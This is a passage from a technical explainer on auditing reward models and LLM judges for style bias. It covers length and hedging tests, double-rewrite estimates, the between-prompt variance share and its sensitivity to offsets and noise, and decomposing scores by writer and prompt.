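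Liu and colleagues compared four reward models and the policies trained on them. When an evaluation controlled for length and Markdown, performance dropped less for policies whose reward models had higher Hard accuracy on chat. This is encouraging evidence that Hard accuracy may predict something about training, but it comes from only four reward models.

According to Wang, Donoway and Murfet, a newer Skywork series, Skywork-Reward-V2, has the best results on RM-Bench for resistance to length and formatting. Skywork's developers trained it on 26 million curated preference pairs. However, three models from this series have a different problem.

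### Padding a correct solution

Fein and colleagues tested those three models along with a reward model from the research institute AllenAI and an older one from the OpenAssistant project, built on the language model DeBERTa. Their length experiment used grade-school maths problems because a solution can be made longer without changing its answer.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times. The researchers checked the answers and kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same language model then rewrote the correct solution much more verbosely, keeping the answer the same, at an average of 477 words. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with the short correct one, and then with the long correct one. A reward model could still favor shorter or longer answers in general, as long as padding the correct solution did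 not make it prefer the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct solution | Accuracy, long correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

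DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they had similar lengths. Its 83.7% comes almost entirely from a preference for long text, and it would have scored well on a benchmark in which correct answers were longer. The four newer models all showed the opposite bias, choosing the wrong solution more often when the correct one was long, and the AllenAI model did little better than chance. Fein and colleagues suggest that the developers' efforts to remove a preference for length went too far.

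Padding makes a solution worse for most readers, so a lower score for the long version is not in itself an error. It is an error if the score is meant to identify correct solutions and it ranks a correct solution below a wrong one. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes. An 8-billion-parameter language model has many chances to add a false step when it expands a solution to almost three times its length, and a solution with a false step deserves a lower score. Anyone who repeats the experiment should check every line of the expanded solutions, not only the final answers.

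Although the newer models penalised length in some tests, Fein and colleagues found that all four tended to score longer responses higher on RewardBench 2, a later version of RewardBench. The rank correlations, which compare the order of values rather than the values themselves, were between 0.27 and 0.47. A reward model can give higher scores for the useful detail in ordinary long responses and lower scores for padding, and a single number for "length bias" would hide this.

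### Adding a hedge

For the hedging experiment, Fein and colleagues used two templates instead of a rewriting model. One was "The answer is" followed by an answer, and the other began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They applied both to correct and incorrect answers from four question sets covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning.

As hedging changes what a sentence claims, the researchers didn't ask for equal scores. They asked for an order. With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, a reward model that is capable on the task should satisfy

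r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

This order allows a hedge to cost a correct answer something, but never so much that a wrong answer overtakes it.

The reward models penalized the hedge far too heavily. When only the correct answer had a hedge, they picked it less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The paper's main text gives this as "22.6%", but its breakdown by model is in percentage points: 9.4 for DeBERTa, 22.6 for the AllenAI model, and 23.1, 27.1 and 30.6 for the Skywork models, which average 22.6. The same tables imply that mean accuracy fell from about 66% to about 44%, a relative loss of about a third.

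Hedging seldom raised a wrong answer's score. On the maths questions, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher than the direct one only 0.7% of the time. But on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, the AllenAI model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether the penalty depends on the reward model's ability to identify the correct answer. They split the questions by whether the model had ranked the direct answers correctly, then compared the direct and hedged versions of the correct answer. On the maths questions, the Skywork Llama model preferred the direct version every time, whether or not it had ranked the answers correctly. On PlausibleQA, the AllenAI model preferred the direct version 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and only 23.5% when it hadn't.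 The maths result looks like a fixed penalty on the phrase, while the PlausibleQA result is closer to sensible caution. Averaging over all five models and four question sets would hide the PlausibleQA pattern.

The experiment covers only one hedge, in one position, in one-sentence answers. A caveat midway through a paragraph of medical advice might lower the score much less, or much more.

### When a rewrite changes the content

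Every result from rewritten text depends on the content staying the same, and it often doesn't. In RM-Bench, right answers in the chat domain average 423 tokens (words or parts of words) with Markdown, 351 in plain text and 40 in the concise version. Cutting 351 tokens to 40 inevitably removes something a reader might want, so a reward model that scores the concise version lower may be responding to the lost information. Even removing the Markdown, which should leave the wording unchanged, cut the right answers in the safety domain from 385 tokens to 172.

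The concise versions in maths and code keep much more of the text than those in chat, at 319 of 500 tokens and 503 of 628 respectively. Correctness is also easier to define in these two domains. The Skywork model's Hard accuracies of 28.4% and 30.7% there are therefore better evidence of style bias than any of the chat results.

The right and wrong answers in the Normal cells are not perfectly matched either. In chat, the detailed plain wrong answers average 406 tokens, about 16% more than the right ones. For dangerous safety prompts, GPT-4o wrote the right responses and an uncensored Llama model wrote the wrong ones.

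Rewrites that make a text longer can also add content. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues' padded answer about the benefits of exercise adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, and says that people "may" see these benefits. If a scorer rates it higher than the original, the cause could be length, detail or caution. This pair should fail the content check if the auditor wants to measure length alone.

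### When the rewriting model adds its own style

A language model asked to change one feature of an answer usually changes others too. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. The difference in score between an original and its rewrite then includes the effect of those corrections.

Their remedy is to rewrite twice. Suppose a casual answer with a few typos scores 2.0 and a formal rewrite scores 3.1. The apparent effect of formality is 1.1 points. The auditor now has the formal version rewritten back into a casual one, which scores 2.7 because the typos are gone. The two rewritten versions differ by only 0.4 points, and this is the better estimate. The other 0.7 comes from the clean-up. In symbols, where Re(y,1) is a rewrite of y that has the feature and Re(y,0) a rewrite that lacks it, the estimated effect for a response that starts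 without the feature is

r(x, Re(y,1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y,1),0))

For a response that starts with the feature, the auditor removes it, restores it, and subtracts the first rewrite's score from the second's:

r(x, Re(Re(y,0),1)) − r(x, Re(y,0))

Averaging over many responses gives the feature's effect. Adding a feature, such as a list, to a response written without it can have a different effect from removing it where the author chose to use it, so the two effects are worth reporting separately. Zhang and colleagues only removed features, so their win rates describe responses that a language model had originally written with formatting.

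Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriting model's side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This holds if the model corrects typos in both directions, but fails if it adds a caveat when making a text formal and deletes it when making the text informal again. The second is that the side changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. This fails if, for instance, a reward model scores lists higher only in text without typos.

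An auditor can check the rewrites by comparing the scores of the original response and the twice-rewritten version, since the two should have the same style and content. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of responses and then changed it back, ArmoRM's scores did not return to their original values. A large shift of this kind means that single rewrites can't be trusted on that data.

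After double rewriting, both versions of an answer read like the rewriting model's prose. If GPT-4o does the rewriting, the measured effect of a list is its effect in GPT-4o's prose, not in ordinary writing. Repeating the test with a second rewriting model and comparing the estimates would help show how much this matters.

### Features that nobody listed

A rewriting test covers only the features the auditor thought of. RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, and a reward model could have equal accuracy in all nine cells while favouring a cheerful opening line or a closing offer of further help. OffsetBias targeted a set of biases that did not include a preference for lists or bold text, so a model trained to be less biased chose lists 84% of the time.

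Testing longer lists of style features helps, but some preferences have no obvious name. Fein and colleagues also found model-style sensitivity in all five reward models, and it doesn't correspond to any single feature that an auditor could add or remove. To detect a preference like that, an auditor has to start from the scores of unedited responses.

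## Comparing score variance between prompts and within prompts

An auditor can look for a style preference without choosing a feature in advance by checking how much scores vary among responses to the same prompt. Suppose several language models each answer the same 500 prompts and a reward model scores every response. One language model opens with a summary, while another writes in short paragraphs and ends with an offer of further help. If the reward model strongly favoured one of these styles, responses to the same prompt would get widely different scores. If they all get nearly the same score, the differences in style probably have little effect, unless they happen to cancel out differences in quality.

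Reward models use different scales, so we need a standard for judging whether scores vary widely. A spread of half a point is large on a scale from 0 to 1 but trivial on a scale from −20 to 20. One possible standard is how much average scores differ from prompt to prompt. The between-prompt share is the between-prompt variance divided by the sum of the between-prompt and within-prompt variances, and it stays the same if we multiply every score by ten. A share near 1 means that scores depend mostly on the prompt, while a share near 0 means that they depend mostly on which response to the prompt is scored.

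### Calculating the between-prompt share

The calculation starts by splitting each score into two parts:

score = prompt mean + deviation

The prompt mean is the average score of all responses to that prompt, and the deviation is how far one response lies above or below it. Here are scores for three writers, A, B and C, who each answer three prompts:

| Prompt | A | B | C | Prompt mean | Deviations |
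|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | +1, 0, −1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | +1, 0, −1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | +1, 0, −1 |

With k prompts and n responses to each, the auditor calculates a between-prompt mean square (MSB) and a within-prompt mean square (MSW):

MSB = n × (sum of squared distances from each prompt mean to the overall mean) / (k − 1)

MSW = (sum of squared deviations) / (k × (n − 1))

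The formulas divide by k − 1 and n − 1 instead of k and n because distances from an estimated mean are slightly too small. In the example, the overall mean is 5, so the squared distances of the prompt means are 4, 0 and 4, and MSB is 3 × 8 / 2 = 12. The squared deviations within each prompt add up to 2, so MSW is 6 / 6 = 1.

MSB is not yet the between-prompt variance. Prompt means would differ a little by chance even if all prompts had the same underlying level, since each averages only three responses. On average, MSB equals the within-prompt variance plus n times the between-prompt variance. Subtracting MSW and dividing by n therefore gives an estimate of the between-prompt variance, (12 − 1) / 3 = 3.67, and the share is 3.67 / (3.67 + 1) = 0.79. A single formula does both steps:

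share = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (n − 1) × MSW) = 11/14 = 0.79

Statisticians call this quantity an intraclass correlation. It estimates how strongly the scores of two responses to the same prompt correlate across prompts.

Differences between writers can matter a lot even when the between-prompt share of score variance is as high as 0.79. Here, A scores highest on every prompt, so best-of-n selection would return A's response all three times. If the scores come from a Bradley-Terry reward model, A's two-point lead over C means a predicted 88% chance that people prefer A's response. If A's answers are no better than C's, that lead is a large style bias.

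### How a prompt offset changes the share

The share can also change while the scorer's preferences stay the same. The table below shows the same scores with two sets of prompt offsets.

| Offsets for prompts 1, 2 and 3 | Resulting scores | MSB | MSW | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (4,3,2), (6,5,4), (8,7,6) | 12 | 1 | 0.79 |
| +2, 0, −2 | (6,5,4), (6,5,4), (6,5,4) | 0 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 0, 0, +10 | (4,3,2), (6,5,4), (18,17,16) | 172 | 1 | 0.98 |

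The estimate is −0.50 because the prompt means are closer together than they would usually be by chance. An auditor can read a negative estimate as a share of about zero.

A leads C by two points in all three rows, so the Bradley-Terry loss, the ranking of the responses to each prompt and the best-of-n choice are the same in each. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, prove the general case. Let a be the prompt effects in the original scores, c the offsets, and e the deviations. The new share is

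[var(a) + var(c) + 2cov(a,c)] / [var(a) + var(c) + 2cov(a,c) + var(e)]

The covariance, cov(a,c), is positive if high-scoring prompts tend to get larger offsets and negative if they tend to get smaller ones. Offsets that cancel the prompt effects make the between-prompt share of variance zero, and large enough offsets bring it as close to 1 as we like. Two reward models that fit a set of preference pairs equally well can therefore have any two shares in that range.

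Filtering across prompts does depend on the offsets. A developer who keeps the three highest of nine scores gets three responses to prompt 3 from the last row of the table, but A's response to each prompt from the middle row. Equalizing the offsets removes the prompts' influence on the selection, so the preference for A alone determines which responses are kept.

Regression on ratings penalises offsets, so training pulls each prompt's mean score towards its mean rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 language models on the same preference pairs with different losses. On the validation prompts of HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, the regression models averaged a share of 0.33 and the Bradley-Terry models 0.54. Shares ranged from 0.46 to 0.64 across five Bradley-Terry runs that differed only in their random seed, and from 0.29 to 0.35 across the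 regression runs.

A third loss used regression with a target of 1 for every chosen response and 0 for every rejected one. These models had a share of only 0.13, although they ordered about 75% of held-out pairs correctly, as the Bradley-Terry models did. The share was probably low because the two targets average 0.5 for every pair, which pushes all the prompt means towards the same level. The share fell less with a smaller Qwen3 model, from 0.43 to 0.34. A difference in share between two reward models may therefore reflect their losses more than their preferences.

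Training can't determine the offsets only because both responses in a training pair normally answer the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require this. If annotators also compared responses to different prompts, the offsets would change the predicted choices and training could determine them. The paper also shows that, when scores follow a normal distribution, responses to different prompts tend to be further apart in quality, so annotators should order them more reliably. But these comparisons are hard to make in practice, since an annotator would have to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than a good bug fix.

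### Separating repeat-scoring noise from differences between responses

A reward model gives almost the same score every time it reads the same text. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses on a different type of graphics processor, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher. An LLM judge usually samples its output, so it may give the same response 8 points one time and 9 the next. If the auditor scores each response only once, this noise adds to the apparent differences between responses.

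Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured the noise in scores from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge scored two responses to each of 29 tasks, rating every response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Variation between repeated scores of the same response made up 44.7% of the variance in the scores. Its standard deviation was about 0.60 points, which gives a single score a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The average difference between the two responses to a task was much smaller than that margin, at 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

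Yagubyan calls the 44.7% "within-question" variance, which invites confusion with within-prompt variance. It measures how much repeated scores of one response differ, whereas within-prompt variance measures how much different responses to one prompt differ. With a noisy judge, each single score has three parts:

score = prompt mean + deviation + noise

Noise raises MSB and MSW by the same amount on average, so it cancels in the numerator of the share but not in the denominator. Adding noise with a variance of 1 to the worked example gives an expected MSB of 13 and MSW of 2, which lowers the share to about 11/17, or 0.65. The apparent within-prompt variance has doubled, even though the judge's preference for A is no stronger. Averaging ten scores per response would cut the noise variance to 0.1 and raise the share to about 0.77.

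An auditor with repeated scores of the same responses can also subtract the noise variance, which is the average variance among scores of the same response. Dividing it by the number of scores averaged per response and subtracting the result from MSW leaves the variance due to real differences between responses. If judges were as noisy as Yagubyan's, whose noise variance was 0.359, and scored each response once, a within-prompt variance of 0.5 would include only about 0.14 from style and quality together.

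The amount of noise depends on the task and the set-up, so it needs measuring each time. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 points. Because the responses differ so little in quality, noise makes up a larger share of the total score variance than it would in a more varied collection. *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026) used one of the same judges to grade written analyses of music. Under one prompting method, a response's scores on each criterion had a standard deviation of only 0.010 to 0.044 points across three runs. Repeatable scores can still be biased. Another prompting method in that study consistently gave lower scores than teachers did.

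Setting a judge's temperature to zero, which makes it choose its most probable output, reduces the noise but doesn't always remove it. Yagubyan also had the judges compare the two responses directly and counted how often a repeated verdict differed from the judge's majority verdict. At the default temperature, this happened 13.3% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At zero, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

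Averaging repeated scores reduces random noise but does not remove a judge's consistent biases. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates the two separately, with additional terms for the wording of the judge's instructions, the choice of judge, and differences in how each judge scores particular items. In a test where three judges rated the safety of 141 responses, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%, and repeat-scoring noise accounted for less than 0.5% because it had largely averaged out. A judge's preference for tidy headings would affect its scores for particular responses, and scoring those responses 50 times would measure the preference more precisely without removing it.

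Repeat-scoring noise also gives a baseline for tests with rewritten answers. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) measures how much a judge's scores vary across rewrites of a response that keep its meaning, then divides that variance by the variance across repeated scorings of identical text. A ratio above one means scores vary more across rewrites than across repeats. A judge that ignored presentation would have a ratio of about one, because the scores of the rewrites contain noise too.

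Responses written by language models also vary by chance. According to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), 10% to 34% of the variance in creative outputs came from differences between outputs that the same model wrote for the same prompt. If each model writes only one response per prompt, an auditor can't separate the model's usual way of writing from random variation, so it is worth collecting several.

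### Comparing the share with human ratings

The right share of score variance between prompts depends on the data. If half of the prompts are easy and half are nearly impossible, most writers will do well on the easy ones and badly on the others, so even a perfect scorer will have a high share. The auditor should therefore compare a scorer's share with the share computed from human ratings of the same responses.

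Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made this comparison on two sets of responses that people had rated for helpfulness. The HelpSteer2 validation set has 519 prompts with two responses each, and each rating combines the judgements of three people. They also used 378 prompts from an older set, HelpSteer, with four responses per prompt. One person rated each of these responses from 0 to 4. They tested six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on preference pairs and three on ratings, as well as several other scorers. For the two Claude judges, each response's score was the mean of ten sampled ratings. The "fixed instruction" columns show results from a further test, in which the same short instruction replaced every prompt.

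| Scorer | Trained on | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2, fixed instruction | HelpSteer | HelpSteer, fixed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | – | −0.01 | – | 0.26 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | pairs | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | pairs | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | pairs | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| ArmoRM | ratings | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
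| URM | ratings | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LLM judge | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LLM judge | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

On HelpSteer2, the share of score variance that lies between prompts was 0.34 to 0.64 for the six reward models and about zero for people. The other scorers tested on that dataset had shares of at least 0.27. On HelpSteer, all eighteen publicly released scorers had shares of 0.45 to 0.65, compared with 0.26 for people. Relative to how much they vary among responses to the same prompt, these scorers' scores therefore vary more between prompts than people's scores do.

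The HelpSteer2 gap is large compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Resampling the prompts gives a 95% interval of −0.11 to 0.10 for the human share, while the intervals for the six reward models all start at 0.24 or higher. The rating procedure may explain some of the gap. Raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which would have lowered the human share if it led them to contrast the two.

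The HelpSteer gap is weaker evidence because a single person's rating is noisy, and noise lowers the human share just as it lowers a judge's. Dividing the share by the reliability of the ratings, the fraction of their variance that isn't noise, corrects for this. HelpSteer has only one rating per response, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reliability estimates from HelpSteer2. These estimates range from 0.48 to 0.83, which gives corrected human shares from 0.55 down to 0.32. A human share of 0.55 would lie in the middle of the scorers' range, leaving no gap to explain. The correction doesn't change the HelpSteer2 result because the human share there is zero.

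People and scorers should also judge the same quality. When people rated the complexity of the HelpSteer2 responses instead of their helpfulness, the human share was 0.63. This makes sense because a question about quantum physics tends to get complex answers from everyone. But complexity does not seem to explain the reward models' high shares. Statistically removing the parts of their scores that complexity and verbosity ratings could predict changed the shares by at most 0.02, and removing the part that length could predict changed the HelpSteer2 shares by at most 0.05.

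The scoring scale also affects the share. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, used as a judge, assigned the highest probability to a rating of 5 out of 5 for 69% of the HelpSteer2 responses, which leaves little room to separate good responses from very good ones. Its share was 0.32 on its average ratings but 0.46 after the researchers replaced those ratings with ranks. Ranking preserves the order of all the responses, and therefore the outcome of any selection, so the difference comes only from the scale. Repeating the comparison on ranks, for people as well as scorers, is an easy way to check for this effect.

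A reward model's between-prompt share of variance can exceed the human share because its between-prompt variance is larger or because its within-prompt variance is smaller. To find out which, the researchers rescaled each reward model's scores to predict the helpfulness ratings as well as possible. On HelpSteer2, the six reward models then had between-prompt variances of 0.13 to 0.19 squared rating points, compared with about zero for people, so they separated the prompts more than the raters did. On HelpSteer, their between-prompt variances were 0.09 to 0.16, below the human 0.22. Their high between-prompt shares there come from small predicted differences between responses to the same prompt.

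### Scoring every response under one instruction

A reward model might score some prompts higher because of the prompt's text, regardless of the response. For example, it might add a point whenever the user is polite. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." If prompt text alone caused the high shares, the replacement would bring them close to zero.

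Instead, the shares stayed between 0.44 and 0.59 for the six reward models on HelpSteer2, as the table shows, and between 0.47 and 0.79 on HelpSteer. The scorers must therefore be responding to something shared by answers to the same original prompt, such as topic, vocabulary or format. Style can contribute to this between-prompt variance. For example, most answers to recipe requests contain a numbered list, so a scorer that favours lists will score those answers higher as a group. An auditor who looks for style bias only within prompts will miss this part of the scorer's style preference.

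Scorers could judge the prompts differently in the two conditions even when the shares were similar. For the older Skywork model, the correlation between a prompt's mean score with the real prompt and with the fixed instruction was only 0.13 on HelpSteer2, while for Tulu-3 it was 0.81. On HelpSteer, the reward models' prompt means correlated with the human prompt means at 0.40 to 0.58 under the real prompts, but only at −0.03 to 0.15 under the fixed instruction. The scorers may also behave unusually with the fixed instruction, because a page about kidney disease, for example, is a strange reply to "Please respond".

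The researchers also did the reverse, giving the same polite but empty reply to every prompt. This reply's score can vary only with the prompt, so it measures a prompt offset more directly. Its correlation with the mean score of the real responses ranged from −0.30 for the DPA model to 0.40 for Tulu-3. Part of Tulu-3's between-prompt variance may therefore come from the prompts themselves, but the six models show no common pattern.

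### Whether differences between prompts carry useful information

Pairwise training doesn't determine each prompt's score offset, so differences between prompt means could be arbitrary. In that case, subtracting each prompt's mean score before filtering would do no harm and might help. If the differences reflect quality, subtracting the means would make the filter worse.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with the 1,512 HelpSteer responses. They kept the 454 with the highest scores, about 30%, and calculated their mean human rating. Then they centered each score by subtracting the mean score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, which two small language models had written for this purpose, and selected again. Centering doesn't change the order of the responses to each prompt, so any change in the mean rating comes from the comparison between prompts.

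With the original scores, the six reward models selected sets with mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33. Random selection would give 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73. Centering lowered the mean rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The rating fell most for the newer Skywork model, where centering replaced half of the selected responses. The new responses had a mean rating of 2.65, against 3.31 for the ones they replaced, so the overall change was 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. For the two Claude judges, the mean rating fell by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

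The loss occurred because centering shifted the selections toward prompts with lower-rated answers. After centering, the selections contained 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst. Another test subtracted only a fraction of the prompt mean, with the fraction chosen on one half of the prompts and tested on the other. The best fraction was zero in nearly every case.

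Results on two other kinds of data mostly agree. For news summaries, rated by how many of the facts in a human-written reference summary they included, centering lowered the quality of the selection for five of the six models, clearly for four of them. For responses to instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, centering lowered the share of selected responses that followed the instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points for every model.

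HelpSteer2 is the most favourable case for centering, because the prompt explains almost none of the variation in people's ratings there. But subtracting the score of the other response to the same prompt did not raise the mean rating of the selected responses for any of the seven reward models tested. A single response is a noisy baseline, which may have hidden a benefit.

Reward models have informative prompt means even though they are trained only on pairs, plausibly because one network scores every text. If the network has learned to score a vague answer below a precise one on the same prompt, it will probably also give low scores when all the answers to a prompt are vague.

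A second experiment tested whether training on prompt means improves selection. For a group of responses to one prompt, the regression loss splits into an error in the deviations and an error in the mean:

loss = average of (deviation in score − deviation in rating)² + (mean score − mean rating)²

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of two sizes on groups of four HelpSteer responses. One version of the training used the correct mean ratings, another used mean ratings shuffled among the prompts, and a third left out the second term. The researchers kept everything else the same and ran each version with five random seeds. The trained models then selected the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts.

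| Model size | Mean rating used in training | Accuracy on pairs within a prompt | Mean rating of selected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7 billion | None | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion | None | 74.2% | 3.202 |

The models trained on correct means selected the highest-rated responses at both sizes and with every seed, by a margin of about 0.1 points. The models trained without means ordered responses to the same prompt most accurately, so a developer who chose a filter by that accuracy would have picked a worse filter. In a related experiment on HelpSteer2 preference pairs, the larger models trained on correct means selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than the Bradley-Terry models did.

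A lower share doesn't always mean a better scorer. In a comparison of nine scorers on HelpSteer, people rated the responses selected by the scorer with the lowest share below those selected by the best scorer. The results also don't show that better filtering produces a better policy. LLM judges found no detectable difference between policies trained on data filtered by original scores and policies trained on data filtered by centered scores.

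## Separating style from quality in the within-prompt variance

The between-prompt share can't settle whether a scorer favours a style, because it doesn't depend on who wrote which response. Suppose a second scorer reads the same nine responses by writers A, B and C that the first scorer read in the worked example, and gives these scores:

| Prompt | A | B | C | Prompt mean | Deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
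| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | +1, 0, −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | −1, +1, 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 0, −1, +1 |

The second scorer has the same prompt means as the first and the same three deviations within every prompt, but which writer gets which deviation varies by prompt. MSB, MSW and the share are therefore still 12, 1 and 0.79. The first scorer gives writers A, B and C averages of 6, 5 and 4, and best-of-n selection with it returns A's response to every prompt. The second gives all three writers an average of 5, and selection with it returns one response from each writer across the prompts.

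### Adding the writer to the calculation

A two-way decomposition splits each score by writer as well as by prompt:

score = overall mean + prompt effect + writer effect + interaction + noise

The prompt effect is the prompt's mean minus the overall mean, and the writer effect is the writer's mean minus the overall mean. The interaction is how much better or worse a writer does on one prompt than those two effects predict. Noise is whatever would change if the writer wrote again or the scorer scored again. For example, the first scorer gives C's response to prompt 3 a score of 6, which is 5 + 2 − 1 + 0. The second scorer gives it 8, which is 5 + 2 + 0 + 1.

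With k prompts, n writers and one score for each combination, the auditor calculates

MS(writer) = k × (sum of squared writer effects) / (n − 1)

MS(rest) = (sum of squared remainders) / ((k − 1) × (n − 1))

writer variance = (MS(writer) − MS(rest)) / k

The remainder is what is left of a score after subtracting the overall mean, the prompt effect and the writer effect. It contains both interaction and noise, and MS(rest) estimates their combined variance.

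| | First scorer | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Writer effects | +1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| MS(writer) | 3 | 0 |
| MS(rest) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Writer variance | 1 | −0.5 |
| Variance of interaction and noise | 0 | 1.5 |
| Within-prompt variance (sum of the two) | 1 | 1 |

The writer accounts for all of the first scorer's within-prompt variance and none of the second's. The estimate of −0.5 counts as zero, like the negative share in the offset example. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which splits LLM judges' scores in a similar way, also counts negative estimates as zero.

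Prompt offsets change the share but not the differences between writers, so Bradley-Terry training does constrain the writer effects.

The second scorer could still have a style bias even though its writer effect is zero. If it adds points for bullet lists, and A used a list only for prompt 1, B only for prompt 2 and C only for prompt 3, the bias appears entirely in the interaction. To find it, the auditor can group responses by style instead of by writer, or rewrite each answer in several styles and use the styles as the columns of the table. If the rewrites preserve the content, the column effects measure style bias directly. A scorer that favours lists on data questions and penalises them in letters could still have a column effect near zero, so each kind of prompt needs its own table.

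### Separating interaction from noise

One score per combination of writer and prompt isn't enough to tell interaction from noise, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of LLM judges, obtained three. At first, the server that ran the judges returned a stored copy of an earlier output for 99.8% of the repeats. The judges would have looked perfectly consistent if Anand had not checked each output's identifier.

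Nearly all the noise in a reward model's scores comes from the writer, so the auditor needs several responses from each writer to each prompt instead of repeated scores of the same response. Auditing an LLM judge requires both multiple responses and repeated scores.

Anand's results also show that writer effects can be small relative to everything else that affects a score. Nine judges scored 42 systems, made from 14 language models with three prompt configurations each, on a scale from 0 to 5. Differences between systems made up only 4.1% to 4.5% of the total variance on two sets of prompts, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, but 19.2% on a third, Arena-Hard. On the same MT-Bench prompts, replacing the judges' generic grading instructions with the benchmark's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers raised that share from 4.8% to 8.4%.

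More prompts make a writer effect more precise, but they don't remove a judge's own leaning towards particular writers. Anand compares the variance in system averages that the judges share with the variance that is peculiar to each judge:

limit for one judge = shared system variance / (shared system variance + system-by-judge variance)

On MT-Bench the limit was 0.60. However many prompts a single judge scored, about 40% of the variance in its system averages would reflect preferences that the other judges didn't share. With only the six current-generation judges, that share fell to about 20%. The limit rose to 0.986 when judges chose between two responses instead of scoring each one.

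### Why the scores alone can't identify quality

The first scorer's two-point preference for A over C is good judgement if A's answers are better and a bias if they aren't. The decomposition is the same in both cases.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes the general problem for a single judge that marks responses against yes-or-no criteria. An error the judge repeats throughout one response becomes part of the variance between responses. An error it repeats on one criterion becomes part of the variance between criteria, and other errors become part of the remaining variance. No statistic calculated from those components can remove the errors.

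Yagubyan interprets the 55.3% of score variance that was not repeat-scoring noise as differences in quality, but a consistent preference for headings would also contribute to that 55.3%. Separating quality from style preference requires evidence from outside the scorer.

#### Blind human ratings

An auditor can ask people to rate the same responses without telling them who wrote each one, then check how much of the writer effect the ratings explain. Suppose people rate A's responses one point higher than C's on average. To convert rating points into score points, the auditor compares responses that the same writer gave to the same prompt, so that the writer's usual style can't affect the result. If each additional rating point goes with 1.5 additional score points, quality accounts for 1.5 points of A's two-point score lead, leaving 0.5 points for style.

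Noisy ratings exaggerate the remainder. If noise makes up 40% of the variance in the rating differences, the estimated conversion rate falls from 1.5 to 0.9, and style appears to be worth 1.1 points. Dividing the estimated rate by the reliability of the rating differences, here 0.6, restores it to 1.5.

Raters can still see the style when the writer's name is hidden. Raters who like headings will give A credit for them, and the adjustment then removes the preference the auditor is looking for. Removing it is appropriate under the user standard, but an auditor who wants to measure content alone can show raters plain-text versions or ask them to check each claim.

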